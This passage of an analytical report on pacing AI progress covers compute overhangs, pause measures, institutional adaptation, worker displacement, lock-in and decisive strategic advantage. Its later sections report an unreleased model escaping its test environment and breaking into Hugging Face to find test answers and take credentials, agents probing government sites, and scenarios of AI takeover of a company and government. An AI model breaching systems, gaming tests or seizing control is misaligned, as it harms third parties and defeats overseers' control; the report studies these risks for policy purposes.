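Plan A tries to deter this by placing each country's data centres where the other could destroy them. The United States would build nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. Forethought doubts this would work. Detecting a violation might take days, by which time takeoff could be over. The other country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy, and its leaders might prefer to join the race instead.

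The alternative is to stop adding chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Forethought leans towards trying this first, because people can easily add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy them. One risk is that algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Another is that developers without enough chips to run large models that reason in readable text might turn to more efficient models whose reasoning people can't read.

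The danger an overhang adds depends on how risky takeoff would have been without it. If takeoff was already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of chips would have kept takeoff slow, with a 10% risk, the overhang could make a manageable process uncontrollable. A three-year pause followed by a two-week takeoff also gives people more time in total than an immediate takeoff lasting a year, but nearly all of that time comes before takeoff. The pause is the better option only if researchers can use it to learn what they need from the models they already have.

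### What happened to other technologies

If overhangs are common, other technologies should have jumped forward after interruptions. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for examples in several hundred graphs, drawn from a database with 135 entries and an earlier set of 21 case studies. An example would show a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, then unusually fast growth because an important input had improved during the pause.

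Only the land speed record came close to returning to its old trend after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and didn't properly resume until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, and once a car used one, the record rose extremely quickly for two years. It then paused again, just short of the old trend. Few people spent much money on land speed records, so in a more valuable field somebody might have tried the new technology sooner.

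The capacity of optical cables stalled and then caught up with its trend, which looks more like an overhang, but the delay came from the technology itself, since the next generation of cables needed three changes to work together. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and found another. Prohibition in the United States might have been a good test, because brewing and distilling continued abroad while American industry improved, but AI Impacts could not find comparable prices from before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

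Several factors may explain why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Scientists replaced it with strict guidelines the next year, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the halt. A ban can also drive away investors and students, who may not come back. And it can slow progress in inputs such as AI chips, since companies have less reason to develop chips that nobody may use.

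The last of these reasons applies poorly to the slowdowns proposed in 2026. Most would let companies keep selling AI, so demand for chips would stay high. The search also found very few cases in which an outside event stopped a technology completely and then ended while an important input kept improving. In the clearest case, progress partly caught up. The history is therefore a good reason not to assume that AI would return to its old curve, but it doesn't show that a large stock of chips would be harmless.

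### Do better algorithms need more chips?

A limit on computing power slows AI much more if researchers need large experiments to improve algorithms. If they mostly need ideas and labour, they can keep making progress while the limit is in force.

According to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach the same performance by a factor of about 3.5 each year. In the paper's model, this improvement depends on computing power for research, so halving the growth of computing power halves the rate of progress. The paper applies the model to OpenAI's forecasts of its own spending, which imply slower growth than in the past. It projects that AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, even without any policy to slow AI down.

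Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether AI could keep improving its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. It describes a shortage of computing power as the best objection to this possibility, but argues that the shortage would probably stop the acceleration only in its late stages. If that is right, a cap on computing power would restrain automated research less than the 2025 forecast implies.

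The contrast between Anthropic and Google in 2026 doesn't settle how much AI labour can speed up research. METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its speed is consistent with a large effect. Google didn't speed up significantly, as one would expect if experiments were the bottleneck, but it might also have automated the parts of its research that mattered least.

### How much time would each measure gain?

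Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, divides "pacing" policies into three types. Input limits reduce the resources that companies put into improving AI. Safety gates stop development until a company meets a standard. Speed limits allow only a certain amount of progress at a time. Leicht thinks pausing and then restarting in a worse position would be a blunder, and wants governments to prepare all three types and use them in sequence.

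The type of limit affects what accumulates while it is in force. Under an input limit, chips that serve customers can be used for research if the limit ends. A safety gate can hold back a finished model. A speed limit lets progress through gradually, so it should cause the smallest jump as long as it stays in force. Leicht expects politicians without a plan of this kind to take blunter measures in a crisis, like shutting a laboratory or banning new models. A sudden ban is also the kind of policy most likely to be lifted abruptly.

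Members of the AI Futures Project have estimated the effect of several measures, mostly with the group's computer model of AI progress. The figures in the table for the first three are medians:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Wait 60–90 days before using each new model in AI research | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
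| Wait 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Limit research on capabilities to 15% of a company's computing power | About a year to the burst of progress that follows automated research |

Lifland made the estimates for the two waiting periods and the delayed training run, and thinks the last estimate is slightly too low. The six-week delay shrinks to a few days because pretraining is only one step in making a model. While the run waits, researchers keep improving their algorithms and data, in effect building up a small overhang that the run uses when it starts.

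During a waiting period, a company does its research with an older model, so it loses only the extra help that the new one would have given. That loss is small while people do much of the work and grows as AI takes over. Each late model also delays its successor, so the delay is larger at the later milestone. Lifland's estimate for the 60–90 day wait is high because it assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, while Amodei proposed the wait only for significantly more capable models. Anthropic has promised to try the 14-day version as an experiment.

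A cap on computing power has a larger effect because it simultaneously reduces experiments, training runs and the number of AI researchers a company can run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power to improve capabilities. Capping that share at 15% would cut it by a factor of about 4.3. If ten times as much computing power makes takeoff five times as fast, this cut would make progress about 2.8 times slower. The AI Futures Project's median forecast is that AI will be able to do nearly all white-collar work by July 2027. Under the cap, the six and a half months of progress from January 2027 to that point would take about 18 months, a delay of just under a year.

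This rough calculation also shows how much the estimate depends on when takeoff would otherwise happen. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) took a model derived from the AI Futures Project's and changed one assumption, the rate at which AI gets better at judging whether a good test result reflects something useful in the real world. In the original model, this judgement improves as quickly as other research judgements, by three standard deviations a year at the 2025 pace of progress. Because such judgement is hard to test, and therefore hard to train, ronbodkin assumed an improvement of only half a standard deviation. This change moved the forecast for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029.

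That shift of 20 months is longer than any delay in the table, and it would also change the effects of the measures. If the work took 25 months without a cap and computing power mattered just as much, the 15% cap would add more than three and a half years. Waiting periods would probably add less delay, since Lifland and colleagues expect restrictions on using new models for research to matter most when takeoff is fast. So the order of magnitude is more informative than the exact figures, and the ranking is more reliable for some pairs of measures than for others. A 14-day wait will almost certainly delay AI less than a 90-day wait, but how either compares with a cap depends on the forecasting model.

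The two measures also slow progress at different levels of capability. A fixed cap on computing power slows progress from the first day, and Lifland and colleagues find that most of the delay comes at relatively low levels of capability, although they most want to slow progress later. Restricting research to older models has more effect at high levels, when AI does most of the work. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (November 2026) judged the two measures about equally good, slightly preferred caps, and suggested combining them if that were politically feasible.

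Companies might evade either kind of limit. A company under a cap could ask another firm to generate training data and count the work as serving a customer. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to log every use of their chips and let independent auditors check the totals. They think even the year gained by a 15% cap would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use that year to put a more lasting agreement in place.

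### OpenAI's training halts

In August 2026, OpenAI halted some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The halt applied to reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release and lasted two weeks, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Some work then resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold while OpenAI studied smaller ones. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the halt would affect later ones.

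A two-week halt is too short for many chips to accumulate, and nobody outside OpenAI has measured whether the company later made up the lost time. The safety measures may delay OpenAI more than the halt did. A new monitoring system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and OpenAI estimates that the system needs about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. If that applied to all research on capabilities, OpenAI would have about a sixth less computing power for the research. By the same rule of thumb as before, a year's progress would take about seven weeks longer. The real effect is smaller because OpenAI monitors only some of this work, but it lasts as long as the monitoring does. As with the DNA experiments, a temporary halt led to lasting restrictions, which makes a full return to the old curve less likely.

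OpenAI halted training of its latest models for the second time in three months after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Voluntary halts are hard to interpret from outside. 刘 reported that after the first halt, some people suspected a company could use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Audited records of chip use would help outsiders check whether a company had moved its computing power to safety work or started a different run.

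## Can institutions and workers keep up, and do the effects of haste last?

Legislatures, courts, employers and workers have to adjust to more capable AI and, like safety researchers, may need more time. Falling behind early on changes the final result only if the damage remains after they catch up.

### When speed alone does the damage

A system that could cope with a gradual change can fail if the same change happens too quickly. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) calls this rate-induced tipping. It can happen without a random shock, and without conditions passing a critical level beyond which the old state is impossible.

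*Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) describes a ball resting in a valley beside a hill. Changing conditions shift the landscape sideways. If it shifts slowly, the ball moves with the valley, but if it shifts suddenly, the ball ends up on the far side of the hill and rolls away, even though the valley is as deep as before. Ritchie and colleagues find this behaviour in mathematical models of an ecosystem, an ocean current and a power grid.

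A small enough change never tips a system into a different state, however sudden it is. So anyone who applies this idea to AI has to argue that today's institutions would fail under advanced AI if nobody reformed them. That seems likely for tax systems that depend on wages, but less likely for contract law, for example.

In the simplest model that Ashwin and colleagues describe, a system follows a moving target and settles at a fixed distance behind it:

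lag = speed of the target ÷ rate at which the system closes the gap

The system tips if it lags behind its moving target by more than a limit called the "tipping radius". If the target moves 10 points a year and the system closes the gap at a rate of half its current size per year, the lag settles at 20 points. If the target moves 40 points a year, the lag would head towards 80.

The made-up example of three paths works with an even simpler rule. Suppose institutions can adapt by at most 10 points a year and can't adapt to AI that doesn't exist yet. The table shows how far they are behind capability:

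| Path | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 8 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-fast | 30 | 60 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Late-fast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Steady | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the harm from a gap disappears when the gap closes, the early-fast path ends up no worse than the steady one. Only the late-fast path reaches the endpoint with institutions unprepared, and they need another six years to catch up. But if a gap above 30 does permanent damage, both fast paths suffer it one year into their fast phase, and the eight slow years that follow the early-fast path's two fast ones can't undo it.

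All three paths average 10 points a year, so average speed doesn't explain the difference. Top speed doesn't fully explain it, because a burst of 40 points a year that lasted only nine months would open a gap of 22.5 points, which institutions could close without permanent damage.

The result also depends on institutions being unable to prepare. If they could, they would use the eight slow years of the late-fast path to reach 80, and would be at 100 by year ten with no gap. They couldn't do this on the early-fast path, because the fast progress comes first.

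An abrupt halt can cause trouble too. Ritchie and colleagues warn that reversing a change too quickly can tip a system into a different state, even if the reversal was meant to protect it. A hospital that had reorganised around AI might cope with losing it over two years but not overnight.

Nobody has measured institutions on a scale like this or knows whether a government has anything like a tipping radius. The evidence about workers is better.

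### Lasting harm to workers

Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people, 3,000 retire each year, and AI eventually eliminates 60,000 of the jobs. If the cuts take 20 years, retirement alone could shrink the workforce by 60,000, as long as nobody new joins. If they take five years, only 15,000 people would retire, so 45,000 would lose jobs they had expected to keep, even though the number of jobs at the end is the same.

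The China shock, a surge in Chinese exports after the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, shows how long such losses can last. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the surge levelled off around 2010, yet in 2019 the American areas most exposed to it still had lower employment rates and incomes than they would otherwise have had. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of jobs in those areas had more than recovered. But young people and immigrants filled most of the new jobs, and few former factory workers moved into them.

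Automation produced a similar pattern a century ago. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied American cities whose telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switching between 1920 and 1940, usually all at once. Ten years later, the women who had been operators were more likely to have stopped working or to hold lower-paid jobs. Younger women who would once have become operators found other work, and their employment rate didn't fall.

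In both cases the damage lasted for much of a working life, while the next generation adjusted. That is brief by the standards of the wash-out argument, but it would cover the whole period that most supporters of pacing worry about. Neither case shows how much of the damage came from speed, because nobody could observe the same change happening slowly. The China shock was also concentrated in certain towns, which would have made it painful at any speed.

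Rodrigo Adão, Martin Beraja and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar explain in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* why some economies adjust slowly. When a technology needs skills very different from existing workers' skills, most of the adjustment takes decades because it has to wait for young people to train and enter the workforce. Adjusting this way might not work at all if AI changed so quickly that skills were out of date before people had finished learning them. Chan and colleagues list displacement that outpaces retraining among the risks of automated AI research.

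### Skills that don't come back

People who keep their jobs may still lose the ability to do them without AI. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who faces many similar tasks and hands a share of them to AI. The person's skill grows with practice and decays when AI does the work. They increase AI's share whenever it does better than they would alone.

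If people hand a fixed share of their work to AI, their skill settles at the same level wherever it started. If the share responds to results, there are two stable outcomes, full skill with no reliance on AI or no skill with complete reliance, and the starting point determines which one people reach. Those heading towards complete reliance may do better work at first, which encourages them to hand over more, but they end up doing worse than if they had never used AI. Huang and Vishnoi cite studies of writing, programming and mathematics that found something like the beginning of this process. People did better with AI, then remembered less or scored lower once it was gone.

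Better AI leaves more people dependent on it. With the paper's default rate of decay, if a person and an AI both have a skill of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the person becomes dependent if they start by handing over more than a third of their tasks. If both are at 0.9, the person becomes dependent if they start by handing over more than about 5%.

Huang and Vishnoi's model keeps the AI's ability fixed, so it doesn't directly address speed, but it implies that speed can matter once AI improves. A learner with a skill of 0.6 who hands a fifth of the tasks to an AI at 0.5 does better alone, uses the AI less and less, and approaches full skill. If the AI improves to 0.9 after the learner has passed that level and almost stopped using it, the learner stays skilled, but if it improves to 0.9 on the first day, the learner becomes dependent. The AI reaches the same level in both cases, so this is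 rate-induced tipping in one person.

The model shows which outcomes are possible but isn't fitted to data, so it can't predict how quickly any of this would happen. Employers and schools could also require some practice without AI. Losing a skill does little harm if AI performs the task reliably, as calculators do arithmetic. The loss is more worrying when people need the skill to supervise the AI. Chan and colleagues point out that AI researchers who stop working closely with their own systems may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

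### The case for slow adoption

If some uses of AI are hard to reverse, it makes sense to begin with only a few uses. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a society that can switch each sector of its economy to a new technology. The technology makes output grow faster but may prove harmful, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back.

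In their example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the danger takes 20 years on average to show itself. Each year without a disaster is therefore mildly good news. After *t* such years,

chance that it is dangerous = 0.2e^(−0.05*t*) ÷ (0.2e^(−0.05*t*) + 0.8)

This falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm and speed up as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises the growth rate from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises the rate to 3.8%.

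In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should take longer to adopt because they assume damage grows along with the technology's power, so a faster-growing technology would do more harm if it went wrong. Waiting also gives up a smaller share of its long-run benefits. But the slower schedule applies only to the later stages. By their formula, the faster-growing technology should begin to spread after about nine years, because its benefits justify some risk in the safest sectors, while the slower-growing one should begin after about 18. The 60-year figure comes from a growth rate just below the 4% at which people in the model discount the future. As growth approaches that rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero, so the exact figure shouldn't be given much weight.

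Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. They may also adopt it first in the wrong sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which can harm democracy while making money for social media companies. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a fixed period and let companies in other sectors choose whether to adopt it.

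This is an argument for adopting AI slowly at first and faster later, which is different from the late-fast path of capability. Adopting it slowly at first lets people find out whether the technology they already have is dangerous. On the late-fast path, they would spend eight years learning about weak AI and then get much stronger AI.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same rate however widely they use the technology. They acknowledge that early use might teach people more, or increase the risk, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. Their model therefore doesn't show whether wide early use of AI would help institutions prepare.

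### Will progress outrun any limit?

Institutions with a limited speed of adaptation would be in more trouble if AI progress kept accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when it would do so without any extra researchers, chips or other outside resources. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model, it happens if

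*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Here, a 1% improvement in algorithms directly increases the further improvement researchers make each year by *a*%, where *a* reflects whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. The same 1% improvement raises AI's capability by *b*%, and 1% more capability increases the yearly improvement in algorithms by *c*%.

If the total is 0.8, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the yearly improvement by only 74%, so the growth rate falls. If it is 1.2, the yearly improvement rises by 130%, so the growth rate rises. Cunningham and colleagues show that fully automating AI research wouldn't guarantee acceleration, because new ideas might become harder to find or experiments might need more chips.

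They also make a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. Acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based partly on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents launched. Over ten points, gains of 9% would make research about 2.4 times as productive, but self-sustaining acceleration would require a fourfold increase. They say the gain per point has been rising and don't rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

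Crossing it would push AI progress towards the late-fast shape, whether or not anyone had chosen it. In the example, institutions end up furthest behind on that path. However, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving AI on research benchmarks, from the broad abilities that most economic work needs. AI might improve explosively at narrow abilities while most workplaces changed much more gradually. Politics and regulation could also slow its use.

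### Do governments act before a shock?

The dates of three major AI laws show that governments can act without a disaster, although not quickly:

| Law | Proposed | Signed | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | In stages, with rules for general-purpose models from August 2025 and power to enforce them from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
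| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators added them during the negotiations. California moved faster partly because SB 53 was its second attempt, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The two state laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which is a much smaller change than the redesign of taxes or welfare that widespread automation might require.

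AI kept improving in the meantime. The Google DeepMind researchers cited earlier estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold a year. At that rate, it grows nearly 70-fold in the 22 months between the proposal of New York's law and its start date.

The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident in July 2026 tested how governments respond to a shock. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the models that escaped were taking an internal cybersecurity test with some of OpenAI's usual restrictions reduced. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers, and gained access to some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered the models it offers to the public.

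OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Within days, six House members from both parties also proposed compulsory security audits, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Lieu's office.

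ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that in September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a regulator had set safety rules. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a campaign group's lawsuit against OpenAI over the breach and a Senate subcommittee hearing the next day. The breach was only one cause of this activity. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about both companies, and elections were approaching.

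Passing AI laws proved much harder than proposing them. In mid-September the Senate had three AI bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in committee, and if it passed, the department would then have 90 days to write the rules.

The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the breach that made it famous, which began in a test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill applies to systems offered to other parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

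The quick response also owed a good deal to earlier preparation. The posted draft of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft published in June. Legislators had therefore been working on bills before the breach, which then drew attention to their drafts. But preparation alone had achieved little in Congress before. In 2024, according to ABC News, a Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, and Congress did little about it.

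By December the proposals had become stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act, that would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The White House moved faster than Congress, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

A faster response helps only if the warning comes early enough. Suppose an incident when capability reaches 30 doubles the speed at which institutions adapt, from 10 points a year to 20. This delays the damaging gap by about six weeks on the early-fast path and by four and a half months on the late-fast path. The damage still occurs on both paths because capability is rising by 40 points a year. Rapid progress may also make the response worse. Chan and colleagues expect it to draw attention to reform, but also to tempt governments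 into rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

### If adoption sets the pace

Institutions might slow fast progress more than it harms them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan agree that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive mainly at the pace that people and organisations change. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar case in their earlier paper, *AI as Normal Technology*. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that the paper puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed the world gradually.

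If they are right, a gap of 60 points could do little harm to workers. If employers took ten years to reorganise around AI, workers would have ten years to adjust, even if capability had risen in two. The shape of the capability curve would then matter much less for jobs than it does in the example.

This protection works only for effects that depend on wide adoption. The Hugging Face breach involved a model that no customer had used, and a criminal group can adopt AI without retraining an industry. AI companies can also use new models in their own research immediately. Kapoor and colleagues take this last possibility seriously but don't assume it leads to superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which would help against accidents and attacks as well as unemployment.

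Slow adoption might also end abruptly. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that routine jobs in the United States disappeared mostly around recessions, although the technology that replaced them improved steadily. If employers put off using AI during good years and then cut staff together in a downturn, workers could face several years of change at once, even if AI's capability had risen gradually.

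## Do early leads in the race become lasting power?

A company or country that leads during a year of fast AI progress might lose its lead when progress slows, or it might use that year to gain an advantage that its rivals can never reverse. Economists have looked for such lasting effects in older technologies and still disagree about what they found.

### Keyboards and reactors

A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1989) models two such technologies and two kinds of buyer, each with a natural preference for a different technology. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Suppose the natural preference is worth 10 points, and each earlier buyer of a technology makes it worth 1 point more. At first, people buy the technology they naturally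 prefer. Once one technology is 11 buyers ahead, even people who naturally prefer the other choose it, so its lead can only grow. If the two kinds of buyer are equally common, chance alone decides which technology gets that far ahead, and this happens after an average of 121 buyers in total.

The winning technology may also be the worse one. Suppose technology A is worth 10 points to its first buyer and gains 1 point with every ten buyers, while technology B starts at 4 points and gains 3 with every ten. Everyone buys A, although B would have been better after 30 purchases.

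In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, Paul David (1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of an early lead that lasts. Typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had it, and offices bought it because typists knew it. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) argued that the Navy study was badly designed and that Dvorak himself may have helped to run it, and they cited a 1956 government study that found retraining was not worthwhile. They also argued more generally that if people are stuck with a much worse technology, somebody can make money by helping them switch, so large mistakes that people can fix shouldn't last long.

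Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) bears more directly on the question about speed. The US Navy chose reactors cooled by ordinary water for its submarines. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly in the 1950s, it chose the same design because it was the furthest developed. Subsidised sales then gave its makers experience that the makers of other designs couldn't match. It is still unclear whether another design would have turned out better.

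AI has some of the same mechanisms. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a company with more customers can afford a larger one, and a good model helps to build the next. But a customer can switch to another company's chatbot in minutes, while a typist needed weeks to learn a new keyboard, so popularity alone seems unlikely to lock anyone in. The objection that Liebowitz and Margolis raised is weaker when a lead is kept by force, because a government that used AI to disable its rivals' weapons wouldn't lose its lead to a better product.

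### From a lead in time to a lead in capability

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a company six months ahead of its nearest rival leads by 7 points. If progress were twice as fast, the same six months would be a 14-point lead. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a company six months ahead has 3.2 times as much as its rival, and if it grows a hundredfold, 10 times as much.

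In the made-up example of three paths, suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader but half a year later. The table shows how many points the leader is ahead:

| Path | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-fast | 20 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Late-fast | 1.25 | 1.25 | 20 |
| Steady | 5 | 5 | 5 |

On the early-fast path, the leader is far ahead for two years, and then the rival almost catches up. If an advantage lasts only as long as the gap, the leader reaches the endpoint with little power over the rival. On the late-fast path, the leader reaches 100 while the rival is at 80.

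The early-fast path is less reassuring if a leader can do something irreversible with a 20-point gap. After one year the leader is at 40 and the rival at 20, and perhaps neither system can do much harm. After two years they are at 80 and 60, which could be the difference between an AI that can break through another country's defences and one that can't. The leader then has about six months to act before the rival also reaches 80.

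### Can one project pull away?

A lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others is called a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom associated it with a fast takeoff, in which a single project suddenly moves far ahead of everyone else. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a gradual takeoff also had at least a 30% chance of producing one.

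Kokotajlo started from Christiano's description of takeoff as similar to the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At takeoff speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead used to be.

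The leading project could use the world's public discoveries while keeping its own secret, so it wouldn't have to invent more than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying would. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its bomb four years after the United States did. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, and leaks and sales cut this to six months. That would equal a 30-year lead in the Industrial Revolution only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

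One weakness of the historical comparison is that a modern army sent back 30 years would soon run out of fuel and spare parts that the older economy couldn't make. Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rivals gain access to 50 new ideas a year, so they need two years to catch up. If progress speeds up tenfold and they gain 500 a year, the same 100 ideas give the leader only about a ten-week lead. The lead needed for dominance also shrinks, from 30 years to 3, but it still amounts to 1,500 ideas, so faster progress has brought the leader no closer to dominance.

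The result is different if every project keeps all its ideas secret. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. They stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, but the distance between them grows. A two-year lead would then put a project 1,000 ideas ahead instead of 100. So a steep curve gives the leader more power mainly when the leader's progress comes from its own secret research. If most of the progress comes from public discoveries, they move both projects forward and the lead in time shrinks.

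AI companies keep many of their methods secret, but they sell access to their models, and a rival can train its own model on the answers (distillation). This makes it hard for a leader to earn money from a model without helping others catch up. Even so, Kokotajlo guessed that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a single corporation to become dominant.

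Automation could make secrets easier to keep. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that if AI systems do all the research, hardly anyone will know enough to leak it, and human spies will have no research jobs to take. But a thief who copied the leader's model would immediately get much of what the research had achieved, without having to understand it. Secrecy would depend more on computer security than on loyal employees.

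Countries are better placed than companies to dominate others. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but doubted that a corporation could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't need to fight the US government. It might gain control of the government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, especially if its own AI systems had already taken over the company.

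### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could grow until everyone else's economy was tiny by comparison. He calls the essay speculative.

Ordinary growth doesn't have this effect. If two economies produce 60 and 40 units and both grow by 5% a year, the larger one always produces 60% of the total. But AI could make growth accelerate, because a larger economy can build more chips and robots, which then do more work and research. Suppose each economy's growth rate in percent is a tenth of its output, so the first initially grows by 6% a year and the second by 4%:

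| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 years | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 years | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 years | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

This formula reaches infinity shortly afterwards, which no real economy can do, so the last row only illustrates the tendency. The earlier rows show how a temporary acceleration in growth could have a permanent effect. If growth stopped accelerating after 15 years and both economies then grew at the same steady rate, the larger one would keep its 86% share.

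Davidson describes scenarios in which one country ends up with more than 99% of world output, some of them involving resources in space. Trade and the spread of technology could prevent this, since a poorer country can grow quickly by buying or copying what a richer one has invented. Other countries might also refuse to sell the leader what it needs. The essay sets aside military intervention to focus on economics, but a country facing permanent subordination would have good reason to consider attacking before the leader grew too strong.

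The estimates by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun even in AI research, and faster research wouldn't automatically make factories grow faster.

### Coups

A few people inside the leading country or company could also use its AI to take power at home. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this could happen even in an established democracy.

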